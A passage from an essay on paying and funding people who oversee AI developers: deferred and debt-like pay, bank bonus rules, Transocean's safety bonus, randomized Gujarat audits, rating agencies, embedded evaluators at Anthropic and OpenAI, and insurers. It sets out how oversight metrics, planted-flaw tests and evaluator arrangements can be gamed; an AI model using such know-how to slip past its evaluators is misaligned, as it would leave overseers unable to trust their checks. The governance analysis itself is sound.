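| $400,000 in deferred cash and no shares | Nothing | $400,000 | None; she always does better by refusing |

Reducing a director's gain is much cheaper than increasing her loss. A director with $32,500 in shares and $325,000 in deferred cash would apply the same limit as one who faced a penalty of $3.25 million on top of her award. A developer could afford the first arrangement, and candidates might accept it.

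The mixture is right only if the company has estimated the outside harm correctly. If a disaster would do harm worth 100 times the company's value instead of 10, the risk limit that counts everyone's losses falls to about 0.1%, while the director's stays at 0.9%. Nobody can measure the harm from a future model, so such a package looks more precise than it is.

### Debt-like pay

Deferred cash that a director loses if her company fails is debt-like pay. A pension can have the same effect if the company goes bankrupt while still owing it, because the pensioner waits with the other creditors for whatever money is left. Economists call such pay "inside debt" because the creditor works inside the company.

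The idea suits companies that borrow heavily, especially banks. *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (Bebchuk and Spamann, 2010) describes a bank executive's shares as a highly leveraged bet on the bank's assets. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million and owes $95 million, leaving $5 million for shareholders. It considers a gamble with an even chance of gaining $6 million or losing $10 million. On average the bank would lose $2 million. But the shareholders can't lose more than their $5 million, so they would gain $500,000 on average, while depositors or taxpayers would bear the rest of any loss.

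An executive with 1% of the shares would expect to make $5,000 from this gamble. Suppose the bank also owes her a $1 million pension. If the gamble failed, the bank could repay only $90 million of its $95 million debt, and she would lose about $52,600 of her pension. Her expected pension loss would be about $26,300, so she would oppose the gamble.

Edmans and Liu (2010) recommended paying chief executives partly in their own company's debt, to deter the kind of risky lending that preceded the 2008 crisis. The insurer AIG, which the American government had rescued, had recently adopted a version of the idea.

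A simpler alternative is a bonus that the executive receives only if the company stays solvent. *Inside Debt* (Edmans and Liu, 2011) argues that debt-like pay is better because it also depends on how much a bankrupt company has left. Suppose a failing company can either close now and repay 80 cents of each dollar it owes, or take a gamble that has a 10% chance of saving it and otherwise leaves 20 cents. An executive with a solvency bonus gets nothing if the company closes, so she gambles. An executive to whom the company owes a $1 million pension gets $800,000 if it closes and can expect only $280,000 on average if it gambles.

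Shareholders may accept debt-like pay even though it makes executives care about lenders. Writing for the World Economic Forum (2016), Edmans explains that lenders who expect a chief executive to gamble charge more interest and impose restrictions, which may prevent good investments. But debt-like pay doesn't reward an executive for making the company grow. Edmans and Liu therefore think most executives should have proportionately more of their company's shares than of its debt. This reason for favoring shares is weaker for an outside director or trustee, whose main job isn't to create growth.

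Studies of debt-like pay mostly measure benefits to investors. *Optimal inside debt compensation and the value of equity and debt* estimated the best mix of debt-like and other pay for each chief executive from the executive's and company's characteristics. Share values rose when companies moved towards that mix, even when this meant giving the executive relatively less debt-like pay. The companies' debt rose in value when they moved towards more debt-like pay. LexBlog's *How Corporate Insiders Perceive CEO Inside Debt* (2024) summarizes research in which corporate insiders viewed such pay favorably, though the researchers mention excessive caution as a possible drawback.

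Alces is more critical of debt-like pay in *The false promise of risk-reducing incentive pay*. She argues that it misaligns incentives, adjusts poorly as a company changes and is inferior to the alternatives. She also doubts that people can work out what a complicated pay package rewards. That objection applies to the mixture of shares and deferred cash in the table, because the calculation can affect a director's vote only if she understands it.

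At an AI developer, the greater weakness is that the people a disaster would hurt most are not lenders. Victims become creditors only if they can sue and win. If they won $15 trillion from a company with $300 billion left, every creditor, including the director, would receive about 2 cents on the dollar. If they won ten times as much, she would receive about 0.2 cents on the dollar, so she would lose almost the same amount in both disasters. And if the company survived and paid its debts in full, she would lose nothing, however many people the model had harmed.

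### Pay rules for banks

British regulators rely mainly on deferral, malus and clawback. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) sets out rules that the regulator and the Financial Conduct Authority adopted in October 2025. The rules apply to senior managers and other staff who can expose a bank to serious risk. A bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of each person's bonus, and 60% of anything above that, for at least four years. It must pay at least half of the whole bonus in shares or similar instruments.

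For a bonus of £1 million, the bank defers £468,000 and can pay £532,000 at once, although the recipient must keep any shares in that first payment for a year. The bank can pay the deferred part in four equal annual instalments of £117,000.

Under the stricter old rules, higher-paid senior managers had to wait up to seven years for some of their deferred pay and then keep any shares for another six to twelve months, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. Banks had complained that long deferral made it harder to recruit, and the regulators wanted British rules to resemble those of other countries.

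The regulators also examined how long bad outcomes took to emerge after the decisions that caused them. In recent years, 70% had emerged within four years but less than half within three, which was a good reason to reject one bank's proposal of a three-year period.

However, paying in instalments weakens the four-year period. After three years the banker with the £1 million bonus has received £883,000, and the bank has only £117,000 left to cancel. More than half of the bad outcomes haven't emerged by then. The Prudential Regulation Authority relies on other measures to cover this gap. It expects banks to withhold all deferred pay from anyone under an investigation that could lead to a cut. A bank can also cut awards from other years, and clawback still applies to money it has already paid. These measures work less well against someone who has left and has no other awards outstanding.

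The new rules also require banks to consider cutting the pay of more senior managers when something goes wrong. Some respondents asked how to decide whether to do so when the managers' link to the problem was unclear, or when outside events such as a market crash had contributed. The Prudential Regulation Authority declined to set a threshold because banks' businesses differ too much. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if a hospital misused a model that executives had released with adequate warnings.

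European Union rules similarly require banks to defer at least 40% of a bonus, and at least 60% of the largest bonuses, generally for four to five years. The United States has relied less on deferral. A 2010 law required regulators to restrict bonuses that encourage excessive risk at large financial companies, but they never finalized the rules they proposed in 2011 and 2016. American stock exchanges require listed companies to recover bonuses from executives, even those who did nothing wrong, if the company has to correct the accounts it used to calculate them. But a dangerous product wouldn't trigger this clawback unless it also led to false accounts.

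Banks partly avoided the British rules by changing the form of pay. ISS's *October 2025 UK Bankers Remuneration Rules Update* (2025) reports that the regulators hope to reverse a shift towards fixed pay that earlier deferral rules caused. A banker with a higher salary and a smaller bonus has less to lose from malus. The figures on when problems emerge help regulators choose a deferral period, but they don't show that deferral made bankers more careful.

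The bank rules would have little effect on an AI developer's trustees. The rules apply to bonuses, and someone on a fixed fee has no bonus to defer. An AI developer that chose to defer directors' shares would need to know how long serious flaws take to emerge. It could record the time between each release and the discovery of a flaw, as the British regulators did for bankers' decisions, but a record of small failures might be a poor guide to how long a disastrous one would take to appear.

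### Transocean's safety bonus

Malus and clawback penalize people after a bad result. Safety-linked pay can work earlier by rewarding steps that a company expects to prevent accidents. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why such rewards can make things worse. When an employer can measure only some parts of a job, paying for those parts draws effort away from the others. If the neglected parts matter enough, a fixed wage may be better.

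Suppose a safety reviewer earns $1,000 for each reported incident she resolves, and each takes her two hours. Every hour she spends looking for an unfamiliar danger instead costs her $500 in pay, whereas on a fixed salary she would lose nothing.

Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, paid its executives a safety bonus for 2010. In April of that year, an explosion on the rig killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico. The company nevertheless told shareholders that 2010 was the best year for safety in its history, based on the two statistics it used to measure safety.

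In a letter to the American securities regulator, Transocean (2011) explained how it had calculated the bonus. Safety made up 25% of each executive's target, divided equally between the two statistics. One was the number of recordable injuries and illnesses for every 200,000 hours of work. A death counted the same as a cut that needed stitches. The 2010 rate of 0.74 was slightly worse than the target of 0.73 and would have earned 95.2% of the target payment.

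The other statistic measured how serious each incident could have been. An incident that could have required minor first aid scored 1 point, one that could have kept someone off work for more than six months scored 15, and one that could have killed scored 30. The managers responsible for the rig or site entered the details, subject to review by the company. Because each incident received only one score, an explosion that killed 11 people would apparently have added no more points than a falling tool that could have killed one. The company beat its target by about 7% and earned 134.8% of the payment for this statistic.

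Based on the two results together, executives would have received 115% of their safety target in the year of the explosion. The chief executive recommended removing the payment for the injury rate, and the board's compensation committee agreed, which left 67.4% of the target. Based on a full year's salary of $900,000 and a target bonus of the same amount, the safety component was still worth about $152,000 to the chief executive.

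The committee had been stricter after earlier deaths. It cancelled the safety payment for 2008, and cancelled executives' entire bonuses for 2009 after fatalities in four regions within a short time. The bonuses therefore depended less on the formula than on the committee's judgement about when to ignore it. After public criticism, including from the US interior secretary, the executives decided to give away their 2010 safety bonuses, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

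Transocean's injury rate may well have measured something useful about routine work on its rigs, but it was a mistake to treat a count dominated by common injuries as a measure of blowout risk. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it paid bonuses for a fall in offensive answers and assumed that the model had also become less likely to help someone build a weapon.

### Boeing and Microsoft

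Boeing's current scheme uses measures closer to the causes of accidents. In 2025, safety and the completion of important projects determined 20% of the company's score for annual bonuses, and financial results determined the other 80%. Boeing developed several safety measures with the US Federal Aviation Administration, including employ 
ees' proficiency, shortages of parts and the hours workers spend correcting defects on each aircraft. More than 100,000 employees receive bonuses that depend on the score.

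The compensation committee judges these measures together instead of giving each a fixed weight. This makes the score harder to game than a formula would be, but also harder for outsiders to check.

Strong financial results can make up for a poor safety score. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had a target bonus of $3 million for 2025. If the safety and projects score had been zero and the financial score 125%, the company score would have been 100% and he could have received the full $3 million. The directors can prevent this by reducing his individual score, which multiplies the company score and can be as low as zero.

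Boeing can also reduce the payout from share awards it granted executives in March 2024 if product safety is poor, according to its note *Share-Based Compensation and Other Compensation Arrangements*. The company can claw back pay for misconduct or negligence that compromises product safety.

An accident has already cost some executives money without either penalty. Boeing's 2023 performance shares paid nothing because the company generated too little cash over three years. Boeing blames this mainly on a strike and on the production slowdown that followed a 2024 accident in which a panel came off a 737 in flight. The accident hurt Boeing's finances because the regulator and customers reacted strongly. A financial target would have penalized executives less if the harm had fallen on people with no influence over Boeing's sales.

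GeekWire reports that Microsoft, which develops AI models, counted security towards executives' pay for the first time in the year to June 2025, after a series of serious breaches. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, received a cash bonus of $9.56 million, up from $5.2 million the year before, when he had asked for a reduction. His operational assessment was 151.67% of target, higher than his financial result of 117%.

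Microsoft's scheme covers executives and concerns security, which is only one kind of safety. Protecting customers' data is a different task from deciding whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. Security is also easier to measure, because a company can count breaches, while its most dangerous model may never have caused an incident.

These schemes reward the people who can make aircraft or software safer, while an overseer's job is to find out whether they have. At Boeing, the directors who score executives don't receive a bonus based on the same score. An AI developer likewise shouldn't give its overseers bonuses based on the scores they assign.

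### What an AI developer could measure

The easiest measure to collect is the number of incidents, such as a model helping with a serious crime or acting without permission. An overseer with a bonus for fewer incidents would gain if staff reported fewer of them or classed them as minor. If the bonus depended on the incident rate, she could gain even as the number of incidents rose. Suppose a model causes 20 incidents in 10 billion uses, and the company then adds 10 billion routine uses that cause 5 more. The total rises to 25, but the rate falls from 2 to 1.25 per billion uses.

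Basing bonuses on avoiding disasters is much harder because disasters are rare. If a careless overseer's decisions create a 1% chance of disaster each year, and a careful overseer reduces that to 0.1%, the careless one has a 95.1% chance of a clean record over five years and the careful one has a 99.5% chance. A bonus of $100,000 for five years without a disaster is worth only about $4,400 more to the careful overseer, who may have done far more work.

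The number of hazards an overseer missed is a better measure of the quality of her work. But most hazards are discovered after a model is released, so an overseer who blocked every release would have a nearly perfect record. An outside team could test her instead by planting known flaws in the material she reviews.

Suppose the team plants 10 flaws among 100 test results. One evaluator reports 8 of them and raises 10 other concerns, while another flags all 100 results. Paying only for planted flaws would reward the second evaluator more. If the company paid $1,000 for each planted flaw and deducted $200 for every other concern, the first would earn $6,000 and the second would owe $8,000. But some of the first evaluator's 10 other concerns might be real flaws that the team didn't know about, and the deduction would discourage evaluators from raising them.

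A company could also ask overseers to estimate the chance of a particular kind of incident and pay them for accuracy. Under the Brier score, a standard method, the penalty is the square of the difference between the estimate and the result, where the result is 1 if the incident happens and 0 if it doesn't. An overseer who believes the chance is 5% minimizes her expected penalty by saying 5%.

The reward for honesty is small when the incident is unlikely. Someone who believes the risk is 5% has an expected penalty of 0.0475 if she says so and 0.05 if she says zero. Even if each point cost her $100,000, she would lose only $250 on average by claiming there was no risk. Accurate estimates of common failures could still help a board decide whose warnings to trust.

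The quality of an overseer's reviews is the most relevant measure, because it doesn't depend on luck. An outside panel could read a sample of her decisions and check whether she had studied the failed tests, questioned the executives and recorded her reasons. The panel should see only what she knew at the time, so that it can't mark her down for a disaster nobody could have foreseen. But an overseer could respond by writing longer reports instead of better ones. Two British banks similarly feared that linking senior managers' pay to regulators' priorities would create a "tick-list" mentality.

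| Measure | How someone could game it | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number or rate of incidents | Report fewer, class them as minor, or add harmless uses to lower the rate | Let outsiders collect and classify the reports |
| Years without a disaster | Take rare but enormous risks and rely on luck | Don't use it for bonuses |
| Hazards missed and found later | Refuse every release | Count needless delays as well, where anyone can establish them |
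| Planted flaws found | Report everything as suspicious, or learn where the flaws are | Check other concerns, and change the outside team |
| Accuracy of risk estimates | Influence how the company defines or records an incident | Fix the definitions beforehand and let outsiders judge the result |
| Quality of reviews | Write for the panel, or help to choose its members | Choose decisions at random and keep executives out of the panel's selection |

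Each remedy needs an honest outsider to do the checking. If a developer already trusts an outside panel to judge its overseers' reviews, it can publish the panel's findings without tying bonuses to them. The overseers would still learn what they had missed, and they would have less reason to dispute the panel's method.

### Cutting an overseer's pay for misconduct

An overseer's pay can depend on how she does the job without depending on what she decides. Suppose a trustee earns $400,000 a year and receives 40% of it in equal instalments over the next four years. By her fourth year she is owed about $400,000 in deferred pay. If she would lose this money after a disaster, approving a release with a 2% risk of one would cost her $8,000 on average and refusing would cost her nothing, so she would no longer be disinterested.

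The trust could instead cancel a trustee's deferred pay only if she hid a test result, failed to disclose a conflict of interest or voted without reading the evidence. Otherwise she would keep all of it, whether she supported or opposed the release. This would give her a financial reason to do the work, though it wouldn't improve her judgement.

An outside arbitrator, rather than the company's executives, should decide whether a board member or overseer has broken the rules. With an outside agent holding her deferred pay, she would still receive it if the company failed.

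Boeing's pay for its own directors offers another model. In 2025 each earned $135,000 in cash and $200,000 in stock units, which become shares only after the director leaves the board. This has much the same effect as the ban on selling that Elson proposed. Boeing also pays the chair of its safety committee an extra $50,000, twice what the audit committee's chair receives. This payment doesn't depend on the number of accidents, so she can't increase it by keeping accidents out of the records.

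## Who pays external auditors and evaluators

A director keeps her seat until someone votes to remove her, but an outside evaluator usually has only a contract, which the developer it evaluates can let lapse. Suppose an evaluation firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer, and its chance of keeping the work each year is 90% if it writes favorable reports and 50% if it writes critical ones. It can expect nine more years of work if its reports are favorable and one if they are critical. A firm with critical findings would therefore give up about $1.6 million in expected profit by reporting them candidly.

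A fixed fee doesn't remove this incentive, because it covers only the current report. Hiring honest people doesn't fully remove it either. A developer that can choose among five honest evaluators can pick the one whose tests find the fewest problems, and the other four will have less work.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which each plant originally chose and paid. The auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw an auditor's certificate for false reports.

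In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or $480 at the paper's exchange rate. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out. Some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

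Together with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They moved about half of the plants, chosen at random, to a new system and assigned each of these plants an auditor by lot. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings.

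In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

The engineers also measured pollution at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% were above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

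Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

The plants also polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network the four economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and Duflo and colleagues found no clear fall in air pollution. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

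The regulator's enforcement practices explain this pattern. It threatened to close a plant, or cut off its electricity or water, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. Honest evaluations of AI models may likewise change little unless someone with the power to stop a release acts on them.

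### Why the parts worked together

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, the central fund, the fixed fee, repeat measurements and pay for accuracy together, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that some parts would have had little effect alone.

An audit team could check up to 15 plants a year. At a profit of 5,000 rupees each, it would make 75,000 rupees. Suppose a team caught filing a false report would lose two years' work, worth 150,000 rupees. With a 20% chance of a repeat measurement, a false report would cost the team 30,000 rupees on average, so a plant would have to offer a bribe larger than that. Without repeat measurements, a bribe of any size would be enough. If the fee only covered the team's costs, the team would have no profit to lose. And if plants still chose their auditors, a team known for leniency could make up its losses with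 work from other plants.

The timing of the accuracy pay suggests that it had an effect of its own. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling as plants cleaned up, then jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, while reports under the old system showed no such jump. This evidence is weaker than the experiment itself, because something else might have changed at the same time.

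Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted a version of the system across the state in 2015. Polluting plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and software assigns the auditors at random. The new rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

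### When borrowers began to pay for their ratings

Gujarat's old audits were so corrupt that some auditors apparently invented measurements. Bond ratings offer a test in a more respectable profession. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and rating agencies grade how likely the borrower is to repay it. Investors originally paid for the grades, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and its rival S&P followed in July 1974.

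*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared S&P's and Moody's grades for the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged borrowers throughout this period. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's before S&P also began charging borrowers, then rose until the difference disappeared. A safer bond market would have raised Moody's grades too, so it can't explain why the difference disappeared.

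The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. It reduced a borrower's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year on a typical bond. S&P raised its grades only for bonds whose issuers probably paid it higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade, as one would expect if the fees were influencing its judgement.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends letting rating agencies charge the borrowers whose bonds they rate. It argues that this gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, despite the conflict of interest. It found that bonds with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage securities at the center of the 2008 crisis.

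But an agency can rank bonds correctly while grading all of them too generously. Such generosity would be a serious fault in an AI evaluation, because a board that wants to stop any release with more than a 1.8% chance of disaster needs to know whether the risk is above that limit. Learning that the new model is safer than a rival's doesn't help the board much.

Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial rules let some investors hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so these investors want generous ratings too.

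Ownership can have a similar effect to fees. Between 2001 and 2010, two investment companies, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated bonds from companies in which these two had important investments more favorably than S&P did. An AI evaluator that took no fees from Anthropic could have the same problem if one of Anthropic's large investors owned part of the evaluator.

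### How AI evaluators are funded

Most specialist evaluators are small. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and describes the field as mostly non-profits still looking for a way to fund much more work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model.

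The field is small, and evaluators often know the people they evaluate. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4, and became a separate organization in December 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI for three years. She told TIME (*Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) that she left partly because she thought a neutral outside body should develop these tests, and that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

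METR says it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. A developer therefore can't cut METR's salaries, but it can make the work impossible by withdrawing access. Donors may have preferences too, since people who give money to METR tend to worry about AI and might be more impressed by an alarming report than a reassuring one. This is a guess, but Fazeli found the same kind of pressure at Egan-Jones.

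Government institutes don't take payment from developers or depend on donors. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, for example. But British law doesn't oblige developers to give it a model before release, so it still needs their cooperation.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI quickly made a similar promise. Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025.

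That partnership could matter more than the evaluation fee. Suppose Accenture earned $5 million from the evaluation and $100 million from its other business with Anthropic. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing that other business by 5 percentage points, the expected loss would equal the fee. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture wouldn't meet that standard if its partnership with Anthropic counts as significant.

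METR's arrangement gives evaluators more independence. Six of its employees began working at Anthropic in October 2026, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They have a desk, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's staff who assess risks from its models. Anthropic withholds customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers and, in general, the design of its models, because METR's staff may also work for other developers.

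METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can remove only passages that fall into narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's criteria also bar such evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. Tom's Guide reported earlier that non-profits would use their own money in the pilots Anthropic was discussing with them.

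These terms followed a dispute over who would control the reports. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control." But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms.

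The right to approve what new firms publish could do them a lot of damage, because an unknown evaluator needs to publish good work to attract other clients and donors, and Anthropic could block it. METR's right to complain about deletions would also help protect newcomers. OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't seeking to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major deletions.

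Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them, because access to a company's computers is less useful if staff won't explain what the evaluators find there. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

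The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who controls the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not reported | Not settled when Anthropic announced the arrangement |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR, if it follows the plan for non-profits | Not reported | METR, apart from limited deletions |
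| OpenAI's planned evaluators | OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | The evaluator, apart from confidential material |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | Taxpayers | The government, or a developer that withholds access | The institute, subject to any terms it accepts for access |
| Gujarat's auditors since 2015 | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed cost | The regulator | The auditor, subject to checks |

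Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, gets most of its money from fees on banks, yet a bank can't remove an examiner it dislikes. Its main alternative is to switch to another regulator by changing its legal status, which is much harder than letting an evaluator's contract lapse.

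### The White House accord and California's bills

On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). NPR found that evaluators still had no uniform rules and much less bargaining power than the companies. If a developer can choose and pay an auditor and still call it independent, the promise won't remove the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's audits.

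Two California bills from 2025 proposed public supervision of AI auditors and certifiers. Senate Bill 813 would have the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers. In its original form, it also gave certified developers a defense against some lawsuits. This could make certification very valuable, which would give developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier. Assembly Bill 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by them. A register would help companies avoid auditors known for misconduct, but it wouldn't stop them from choosing the most lenient registered auditor.

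### Copying Gujarat's system

A public body could collect fees from developers and assign evaluators itself. If five developers each paid $20 million a year, the body would have $100 million a year to spend. A company worth $1.5 trillion could easily afford that fee.

An evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where this learning is slow. Three months of learning would take up a quarter of a one-year assignment but only about 6% of a four-year one. Over four years the evaluator might grow friendly with the staff, but she wouldn't need the developer's approval to keep her job.

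Checking an evaluator's accuracy would be harder. A second team could repeat a fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, as the engineers did in Gujarat. But two competent teams may disagree about whether a model could help build a weapon, whereas the amount of soot leaving a chimney has a correct value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it's very hard to know whether test results apply outside the test setting. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team might only lead them to use the same methods and miss the same dangers.

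Random assignment and payment from a common fund are the safer parts to copy because neither requires anyone to know the right answer. Random assignment does require enough qualified evaluators, since a developer could befriend both firms if there were only two.

### Paying for unsafe companies caught, or taking money back for those missed

A government could also pay private regulators according to results. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways of doing this. Under a bounty, the government pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe AI company. Under "vigilant incentives", the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that missed an unsafe company it should have caught.

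In the model, each regulator decides whether to be thorough or cursory. Being thorough costs 1 unit and gives the regulator a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A cursory regulator catches none. The government's payment is 1.2 units. Companies see how thorough their regulator is before they decide whether to take precautions.

Companies compete in pairs to bring a new system to market. In the main example, those that skip precautions work 1.5 times as fast but have a 60% chance of causing a disaster. A regulator that catches such a company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

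The table gives a regulator's profit in each situation, using these numbers.

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, cursory | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, cursory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under vigilant incentives, a regulator overseeing two unsafe companies keeps the payment only if it catches both. A thorough regulator has a 36% chance of catching both, so it loses 0.57 when companies are always unsafe.

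The bottom row matters most, because companies that can see how hard a regulator is looking will adjust their behavior. A larger bounty wouldn't help. With a bounty of 5 units, a thorough regulator would make a profit of 2 units as long as companies stayed unsafe. But once companies became careful, the regulator would catch nobody and lose 1 unit. It would then stop looking, and the companies would become careless again.

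Vigilant incentives reward the regulator for deterring unsafe behavior. The payment must exceed 1/(1 − q²), where q is the chance that a cursory regulator catches an unsafe company. This threshold rises from 1 unit when q is zero to 1.33 units when q is 50%, because a cursory regulator would then sometimes keep the money by luck.

Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy whoever was doing better. Bounties had almost no effect. Vigilant incentives made many regulators thorough in cases where society would benefit from more caution, though some remained cursory. One reason, shown in the top row, is that a regulator earns an extra unit by being cursory when every company is already safe.

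Very large payments did harm in the simulations, because regulators kept slowing companies down even when the benefits of speed outweighed the risk. This mattered less when Bova and colleagues assumed that a disaster would seriously hurt people outside the company.

The main difficulty is that the government must discover what the regulators missed. If it can do that reliably, it may need the regulators less. Repeating tests on a random sample, as in Gujarat, is a cheaper solution because the government wouldn't have to examine every model itself.

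The model also leaves out false alarms. A real evaluator could protect her fee by calling every AI system dangerous, so the government would also need a penalty for baseless warnings, like the deduction in the planted-flaw tests.

Reputation can have the same effect as a bounty. Bova and colleagues warn that if evaluators win new work mainly by exposing failures, they have the same reason to lose interest once companies behave well. A donor or public fund could avoid this by paying for a fixed program of tests and judging their quality, whether or not they find failures.

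### Insurers

An insurer has a reason to check a developer carefully because it pays for some of the damage if it misjudges the risk. It can charge a careless developer more, require safety measures, inspect the company or refuse to cover it. But insurance also makes the developer less careful, since someone else will pay for an accident. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

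Trout collects examples of both results. Insurers have enforced private safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. They have also underpriced their policies to win business and encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information that might be used in court.

Like a borrower choosing a rating agency, a developer can shop for an insurer that asks few questions. A lenient insurer will eventually have to pay claims, but a disaster may not happen for a long time. By then the insurer may have taken most of its more careful competitors' customers.

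Insurers also have limited liability for the largest disasters. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and a thorough evaluation would reduce the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The insurer's expected claims would fall by $5 million, so it wouldn't spend more than that on the evaluation. If the disaster would do $15 trillion of harm, as in the earlier example, the same evaluation would be worth $75 billion to everyone combined.

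Trout thinks insurance won't do enough without help from legislators. He suggests requiring a few major developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks, preferably from a specialized mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The law would bar developers from using an insurer they own outright, since they would then be checking themselves and paying their own claims.

In a mutual insurer, each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want the others to be careful. The developers might also agree to be lenient with one another, because they all want to release models quickly. A mutual would be more trustworthy if a public body chose its evaluators and the developers' premiums paid for them.

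## Removal, legal liability and reputation

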